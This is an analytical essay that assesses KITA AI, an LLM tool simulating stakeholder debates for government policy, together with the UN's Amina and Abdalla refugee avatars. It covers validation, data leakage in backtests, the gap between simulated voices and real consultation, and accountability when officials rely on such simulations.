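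Kreutner and colleagues' perturbation is even harder to interpret. They had an LLM rewrite the parliamentary speeches to argue the opposite side but left the proposals unchanged. Centrist personas voted much as before, but far-left and far-right personas voted against the proposals far more often. The researchers see this as a failure to keep views that differ from the model's own, but one could argue that a good debater should respond to new arguments. Changing facts about a policy avoids some of this ambiguity, though nobody can know for certain what the real government would have done with a worse register.

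A further difficulty is that KITA AI's perturbation pipeline builds on backtesting, which searches the web. If the scenario puts the register's coverage at 20% and the Contextualizer finds an old news report with the true figure of 90%, the agents receive contradictory evidence. An agent that relies on the report would appear to be answering from memory, so the tester would need to alter the retrieved sources too. *LastingBench* (2025) does something similar for reading tests by rewriting key passages to contradict what the model learned in training.

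### What a match with history would prove

If KITA AI passed a backtest with no leaks and easily beat the simple baselines, that would show it can predict what governments decide. It would be poor evidence that the debate gave fair weight to each group's interests, because governments also respond to who funds a campaign, who controls the ruling party and who can block a road.

A backtest can penalize KITA AI for finding an objection that the government missed. For example, a government might have chosen the fuel cap, Q, after taxi drivers shut down the capital, without asking the fishing crews. If KITA AI ended with Q plus a diesel allowance for boats, the backtest would record an error, even though the tool's makers want it to find such objections. A version that left out the boats and chose only Q would get full marks.

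KITA AI would also have trouble predicting decisions that depend on power, because its debates give a group no extra weight for having more members or money. Kreutner and colleagues note that a real member of parliament who defies the party may lose a place on the ballot, while a simulated one risks nothing. Le and colleagues add that public records underrepresent private negotiation, so even a tool designed to model power would lack much of the evidence it needed. If KITA AI still matched history repeatedly, leakage would be the first explanation to check.

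This defence of a mismatch can become an excuse. If every departure from history counts as a success for excluded voices, no result can count against the tool, and even a program that chose policies at random would look inclusive. Governments also sometimes have good reasons for their decisions. A ministry may, for example, have rejected a boat allowance because an earlier one ended up on the black market. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a departure, and look for it in the records of the case.

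It is more useful to test the parts of a report separately, because a past case leaves other evidence besides the final decision.

| Part of the report | Past evidence to compare it with | What a good match would support |
|---|---|---|
| Groups on the roster | Later complaints, lawsuits and audits | The Agent Builder finds affected groups |
| Objections | Petitions and records of hearings | The debate raises real concerns |
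| Estimated effects | Later prices and household surveys | The forecasts are accurate |
| Surviving proposal | The law that the government adopted | The tool can predict government decisions |

The last row matters least for KITA AI's purpose, yet it is the only one that the makers' description of backtesting mentions.

### Tests that suit the tool's purpose

A better backtest would use policies that harmed a group nobody had considered at the time. The tester would give KITA AI only information from before the decision, then check whether that group appears on the roster and whether its objection reaches the report. The test would also need policies for which later reviews found no neglected group. Otherwise a tool could succeed by listing as many groups as possible, and an official would not know which warnings to take seriously. Leakage is a particular danger here because a scandal attracts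 far more coverage than the decision that caused it. Obscure cases would reduce this risk, and policy debates that are still open would reduce it further.

Some of the most useful evidence would come from affected people. A researcher could first ask fishing crews what worries them about Q, then have them read a mixed list of objections from KITA AI's fishing persona, interviews with crews elsewhere, and people with different concerns, such as hotel cleaners. The researcher would rewrite all the objections in the same plain style so that the crews couldn't recognize KITA AI's by their polished prose.

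The crews would mark each objection that someone in their position might raise. If they recognised 75% of the simulated objections, 80% of those from other crews and 20% of the cleaners', the persona would have done well. Without the cleaners' objections, the 75% might only mean that people agree with any reasonable complaint. The answers to the opening question would help show what the persona left out. If half the crews mention debts to the boat owners and these debts never appear in the transcript, the persona has missed something important, even if the crews recognise everything it said.

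A different experiment could test whether KITA AI's report helps officials. Half of a group of officials would receive its report on a draft policy, and the other half would receive a report written by one LLM from the same sources. All of them would list the groups that the draft might harm and suggest amendments. The researchers would compare the lists with findings from interviews in the affected places, and ask people there to judge the amendments without knowing which report had prompted them. They should also record how long each official took, because a longer report might help only by making officials spend more time on the problem.

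## Simulated voices, real consultation and the final decision

Suppose a ministry runs KITA AI on its fuel subsidy, reads the simulated fishing crew's objection to proposal Q, and adds a diesel allowance for boats. Real crews may well be better off, but nobody who fishes has heard of the proposal, so it would be odd for the ministry to say it had consulted the fishing community.

### What a simulated council can supply

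Consultation means asking real affected people for their views before a decision. This is a modest standard, because a government can listen to everyone and still do as it likes. Participation also gives people some control over the process, such as a say in which options the government considers. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) distinguishes between communities as subjects, whose behaviour others observe and model, and communities as participants, whose knowledge and priorities shape the process.

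Representation is harder to define. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, took it to mean making present someone who is absent. Some theorists had defined a representative by authorisation, as when voters elect a member of parliament to act for them. Others had defined one by accountability, meaning that the representative must answer to those people afterwards. Pitkin thought both definitions left out what a representative should do in between, which is to act in people's interests and respond to their wishes.

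The fishing crew's agent has no authorisation, because the Agent Builder chose its persona, and no accountability, because no crew can dismiss it. It can serve the crews' interests by pointing out that Q leaves out boats. But it can't respond to their wishes, since what they say reaches it only if the Contextualizer happens to find it online. An economist who speaks up for fishers uninvited also lacks authorisation, though the fishers can argue with the economist.

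A KITA AI council can therefore supply arguments on a group's behalf, and some resemblance to the group if the personas are accurate, but not consultation or participation. The makers accept this in their system paper, warning that the tool's results "should not be regarded as consultations with the population". On its web page, however, the United Nations University calls the panel a council and promises that vulnerable voices will be "mapped, evaluated, and respected". The argument graph maps arguments and the Report Engine evaluates proposals, but software can't ensure that ministers respect a group, and respect for fishing crews would normally include asking them. An official is more likely to see the web page than the last section of a technical paper, so the warning belongs at the top of every report the tool produces.

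### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

Another part of the United Nations University, a New York think tank called the Centre for Policy Research, had already tried simulating vulnerable people, which led to a public argument. In May 2025 the centre presented two AI characters from the war in Sudan. Ask Amina plays a refugee in Chad, and Ask Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of the refugees fled. The idea came out of a class on AI for conflict prevention taught by Eduardo Albrecht, a senior fellow at the centre, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025).

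*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes how the characters work. Amina is a middle-aged woman in the Metche camp, where most refugees are Masalit people from Darfur, and Abdalla is a young man whose unit operates around the city of El Geneina. Neither is a copy of a real person. The commercial service HeyGen supplied the talking video avatars and used OpenAI's LLMs to generate their replies. Before replying, the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

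Albrecht considered the way the project assembled those documents to be new. He used what he calls "anthropologist agents", which search for material about a population and organise it without step-by-step instructions. For each character, the agents gathered several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and a similar number of cultural sources, including folklore, religious texts, local news and diaspora forums. Few people in Darfur can get online, partly because fighters destroyed the telecommunications network, so much of the digital material came from people who live elsewhere.

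Albrecht tested Amina with 20 questions from four surveys that were not in the collection. He counted a reply as correct if it matched the most common answer among real respondents, and Amina got 16 right, or 80%. The working paper includes every question and reply, so readers can compare Amina's score with that of a program that always answers yes.

| Type of question | Number | Amina correct | Always "yes" correct |
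|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, and the usual answer is yes | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Yes or no, and the usual answer is no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple choice or open | 8 | 8 | Not applicable |

On the yes-or-no questions, the simple program outscores Amina ten to eight. The two questions usually answered "no" were both about schooling. Amina said that she had some education, although 77% of the women surveyed had none, and that her children had gone to school in Sudan, although 54% of households said theirs had not.

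Amina did better on the other eight questions, but some of these were easy or repeated. Two of the 20 questions asked whether most refugees were women and children, and Amina answered both with the survey's figure of nearly 90%. The character probably got that figure from another report or from the LLM's training, which Albrecht acknowledges he could not check. When asked which of four dangers she had faced on the journey, Amina named three and was marked correct.

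The test was partly a poor match for Amina. Seven questions came from surveys of refugees in Chad published in 2021, but in her story she leaves Sudan in 2023. Three of her four mistakes were on those seven questions. Albrecht also warns that the sample is small and that Amina may answer the same question differently another time.

The larger problem for a tool like KITA AI is that nearly all the questions concerned circumstances, such as where a family gets its food, and none covered what refugees would think of a proposed policy. An 80% score on such questions is very weak evidence that a persona could represent anyone in a debate about a fuel subsidy.

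The test of Abdalla was a short mock negotiation over aid convoys to the city of El Fasher. Abdalla asked for route plans, insisted on military escorts, and accepted community monitoring of aid distribution. When the negotiator asked for UN monitors at checkpoints, Abdalla proposed joint teams of RSF personnel and neutral observers instead. Albrecht found this mixture of resistance and cooperation typical of talks with armed groups, but he did not compare it with a record of real talks. A trainee who practised on Abdalla might come to expect real commanders to say that "humanitarian principles must be upheld" and offer a compromise within minutes.

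Albrecht then had the two characters discuss what would make life better in the region. Abdalla called Amina's perspective "very important" and agreed with her about food, water, health care and education. Amina eventually brought up the effect of Abdalla's actions on innocent people. Albrecht saw surprising points of agreement in this exchange, but LLM agents agree readily with almost anyone, so the exchange is weak evidence that a real refugee and a real RSF commander would agree.

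### How people reacted

The centre showed the characters to humanitarian workers, mediators and development experts at a workshop that May. United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* notes that speaking there did not amount to endorsing the technology, and many participants clearly did not endorse it. Albrecht later reported in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025) that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees could tell their own stories. Others said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life", and feared that the characters would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Some thought the characters could help aid workers notice their own prejudices before meeting real refugees.

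The press picked up the story in July. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* described a conversation with Amina, who said "I'm hanging in there, yeah", and pointed out that the UN itself regards the dehumanisation of refugees as a major problem. The article called the characters' replies "generic and stilted", as if they came from UN reports instead of interviews with refugees. Much of the source material did come from such reports.

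In *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*, Albrecht said that he and his students were "just playing around with the concept" and were not proposing it as a solution for the UN. His working paper was also cautious, recommending small pilots "if at all". But it also suggested that Amina's quick replies could help make a case to donors about which population to prioritize, which would affect who gets food.

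The paper's firmest recommendation was that the communities portrayed should have real authority over such characters. Refugee-led organisations from Darfur, for example, should review and approve Amina and have the right to change the system or direct its development. The paper reports no such review of Amina before the public could talk to her.

KITA AI's system paper does not cite this work, although an earlier article by Albrecht, *AI Agents in Global Governance* (May 2025), quoted researchers at the Macau institute on using AI to speak for marginalised groups.

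### When real consultation is slow, dangerous or absent

The case for simulated voices is strongest where people would otherwise go unheard. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 in West Africa, interviewing people in person was dangerous, and aid workers who knew little about local approaches to health struggled to contain the disease. Albrecht says that without simulated people, organisations in such a crisis may have no data at all. Even a rough simulation might then be an improvement.

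Real consultation also has faults. Humanitarian interpreters are often untrained. People may adjust their answers when they think the questioner controls their rations, and those who join a focus group may not be those in greatest need. In the fuel case, a deckhand who owes money to a boat owner may say nothing at a public hearing the owner attends. A persona could raise the issue of debt without exposing any deckhand to punishment.

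But a character like Amina, which is based on dozens of surveys and reports, is likely to work best where people have already answered many questions, which is where a government needs it least. Governments also rarely have to choose between a simulated character and no data. A ministry that can't send interviewers to an island can usually phone someone at the harbour or ask the nurse who visits every week.

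A rough simulation can also be worse than none. A ministry that knows it lacks information may keep a decision small and reversible, but a confident answer from a persona may lead it to proceed without that caution. Albrecht concedes that extra data can increase harm if people use it irresponsibly.

Tight budgets make it likely that simulations will replace real surveys as well as fill gaps. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) calls AI the "technology of humanitarian austerity", because needs are growing while funds shrink. Albrecht wants simulated surveys to supplement those done in person, but he also stresses that the simulated ones cost a fraction as much. A budget officer who reads both points may well cut the fieldwork. The next simulation would then rely on older surveys, and its answers would become less accurate without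 anybody noticing.

UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, describes two uses of synthetic data that carry less of this risk and still require someone to talk to refugees. If models could capture the diversity of a real population, they might estimate the answers of people who drop out of a survey, or identify which questions are worth asking so that a camp visit takes less time.

Another objection is that a simulation can create false legitimacy. Albrecht warns of an "illusion of community engagement", in which artificial representations replace real participation. A report that gives the fishing crew a name, a livelihood and three paragraphs of argument looks like the record of a meeting, and a busy member of parliament may mistake it for one.

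People also have no way to correct what a persona says for them. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system that partly addresses this problem. Its user debates policy with simulated personas and can contest, add or revise arguments. Georgina Curto worked on both systems. In a ministry, though, the user would be an official. If a fishing crew used the system instead, its members could contest or revise the arguments made on their behalf.

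Albrecht would go further and let communities opt out of being simulated. It is easy to understand how one person could opt out, but harder to see how a group could. If the fishing association, which the boat owners run, refused to have the crews simulated, it would also remove the deckhands' complaint about debts from the debate.

### Three preconditions

In April 2026 Luo and colleagues proposed three conditions for using such simulations in policy. They worried about misuse as well as error. A simulation of immigrants could help a government design better health care or schooling for them, but it could also help it find the most effective way to deport them. KITA AI has a milder version of this problem. A ministry could use the debate to learn which group's objections are easiest to answer, or what small concession would stop the taxi drivers from striking.

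| Precondition | What it requires | KITA AI's published record |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical results | Validation against what the community reports, data gathered with its help, and a statement of the differences within the group that the model misses | The makers warn of bias and ask experts to interpret the agents' reasons, but report no validation with any community |
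| Do not simulate people without their participation | A role for them in designing, checking and interpreting the simulation | UN stakeholders and Indonesian policymakers voiced the needs behind the design; the system paper names no role for affected groups |
| Do not simulate without accountability | A record of who made each choice, independent validation, and a way for affected people to contest the result | Each run leaves a transcript, but the makers did the reported trials themselves and name no complaint route |

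On this evidence, KITA AI partly meets the first and third conditions but does not meet the second. The system paper is only a few pages long, so the makers may have done more than they describe. Such shortfalls are also common. Albrecht cites an index of 67 AI agent systems in which fewer than one in ten developers reported an outside safety evaluation.

The first condition would be hard for KITA AI's developers to accept in full. If developers can't validate a simulation of some group, Luo and colleagues want them to leave the group out and say so prominently in the policy record. This would often exclude the groups KITA AI is meant to include. But a report stating that deckhands were not simulated and should be asked directly might protect them better than three paragraphs of invented views, because readers would see that the deckhands' views were missing.

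Luo and colleagues support this condition by claiming that there is no independent truth to check a simulation of marginalised people against, because past discrimination shaped the historical data. This claim is too strong, because their own remedy is to compare the simulation with what communities report about themselves, which researchers can find out by asking them.

On the second condition, they distinguish inviting people to comment on finished results from letting them shape the simulation. In the fuel case, a fishing crew that sees only the final report can say that the diesel figures are wrong, but if it helps to write the scenario, it can also say that the choice between P and Q is the wrong question because it needs a second pump on the island. Such involvement takes time, and a ministry that can arrange it for every group has less need of a simulation. It would make most sense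 for a persona that officials plan to use repeatedly.

KITA AI does best at recording choices. Its transcript provides part of that record, along with some of the traceable sources and explanations that Albrecht recommends. The transcript can't show what the LLM learned in training, and it doesn't record why an official deleted a persona or how many earlier runs the ministry discarded. Luo and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each consequential choice. A ministry could list these names on a one-page form attached to every report.

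### Would a perfect simulation be enough?

Many of these objections would weaken if personas became accurate. W. Russell Neuman considers how accurate they could become in *Justice After Identity* (2026), a draft essay from October. He is fairly hopeful about LLMs and suggests that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people might approach a "view from everywhere" that no individual has.

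Neuman distinguishes three levels at which a persona can resemble a group. It can use the group's words and stories, match its average opinions, or reproduce the way its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree among themselves. He argues that only the third would justify treating the persona as a serious simulation of how people reason. Amina's replies, sprinkled with "ya" and "mhmm", show that the first level is easy to reach.

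Neuman thinks that personas validated in this way could help policymakers find affected groups and anticipate objections. But he says they could not replace participation, because "people possess not only opinions but political standing". He calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". A government that owes a community a consultation can't meet that obligation by asking a model what the community would say.

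A hearing can be worth a day's lost catch even if the ministry already knows exactly what the fishing crews will say, because it does more than collect opinions. The crews can refuse to answer the question, offer a bargain, learn that the farmers have the same complaint, and hold the minister to a promise made in front of witnesses. Albrecht adds that participation is itself a right and helps people trust their institutions. In the budget discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran with 746 people, participants were more satisfied when they joined in themselves than when an AI agent represented them.

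The sceptic has a stronger case against hearings as they are often run. A ministry also gives people little standing when it has already drafted the law and holds the meeting at noon on a working day, in a language half the coast doesn't speak. A good simulation might produce better policy than such a meeting. But people who attend the meeting can tell a newspaper it was a sham, while people whom a ministry simulates may never know that it did so.

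### Whether humans really decide

An official makes the final decision, so KITA AI formally "keeps decisions in human hands", as the United Nations University says. But before the official chooses, the software may already have selected the affected groups, written their objections and scored the proposals.

Luo and colleagues argue that legislators and agency heads often lack the technical knowledge to question a simulation, so they have to defer to it instead of using their own judgement. The argument isn't based on measurements of how officials behave, and experimental evidence is more mixed. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more inclined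 to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them careful.

These results are evidence against the idea that officials obey anything a computer produces. They are less reassuring about KITA AI than they seem, because officials often defer to experts too, and a debate between lifelike personas is a different kind of advice from a prediction. The finding about stereotypes suggests that an official who already thinks of fishers as stubborn might accept a stubborn fishing persona without checking it.

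KITA AI has one protection against officials deferring to it, since a report that ends in disagreement gives them no single answer to follow. This protection is weaker when the argument graph leaves only one proposal.

Responsibility can also become unclear when an AI system deliberates and a person decides. United Nations University's *Artificial intelligence and deliberation* asks whether the blame for a bad outcome belongs to the person who relied on the system, the organisation that deployed it or the developers. It recommends keeping logs that independent auditors can review and assessing likely harm before deployment. Under the simplest rule for the fuel subsidy, the minister answers for the decision and may not blame the tool.

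The UN Chief Executives Board's 2022 *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists ten principles. The most relevant to KITA AI are human autonomy and oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, and inclusion and participation. Under the principle of human autonomy and oversight, as ICTworks reprints it, UN organisations should ensure that AI systems "do not overrule freedom and autonomy of human beings".

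The ten principles guide organisations in the UN system, so they cover the University when it builds and runs KITA AI. A national ministry is not part of that system. It could use the same tool, on a page bearing the UN emblem, without following any of the principles, unless its own law or a condition of access requires it to.

### Three uses of the same transcript

KITA AI would run the same debate about the fuel subsidy whether a ministry used it to prepare for a hearing, to replace the hearing, or to defend a choice it had already made.

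Preparing for real consultation is the most defensible use of simulated voices. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a similar tool for live discussions. When students discussed their university's sustainability policies, GPT-4o invented three stakeholders whose perspectives were missing, at least one of them with little interest in sustainability, and generated responses and questions from them. A ministry could likewise use the fishing persona's objections to prepare questions for crews on the coast, such as how much diesel a boat burns, who holds the payment card, and whether a post office is within reach. If a question is misguided, the crews can say so with little time lost.

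An official who arrives with twelve prepared questions about diesel may leave no time to discuss debts to boat owners, which no persona mentioned. It is better to ask people first what worries them about the proposal, and then turn to the prepared questions. The official should also invite groups that were not represented in the simulation, since a hearing planned from it could repeat its omissions.

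Replacing the hearing removes the chance to find such mistakes. A subsidy reform usually takes months, so a ministry can seldom claim it had no time to visit the coast. But in a real emergency, such as a storm closing the port when the island has six days of fuel, officials rationing that fuel might reasonably use a simulation to think of needs they had overlooked. They should still telephone whoever they can reach, make the ration temporary, and set a date for hearing from the islanders before anything becomes permanent.

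The worst use of KITA AI is to justify a decision already made, and the variation between runs makes this easy. Suppose a proposal survives in only 30% of debates. A minister who wants it and orders five independent runs has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of getting at least one in which it survives. The ministry could then publish that transcript, which would be genuine KITA AI output.

A reader could detect this only with a complete log of the date and settings of every run, including the ones the ministry disliked. KITA AI could keep such a log automatically and attach it to each report. It would also help to have a rule that officials may write that the problem of boats came up in a simulation, but may write "the fishing community told us" only if someone from that community did.
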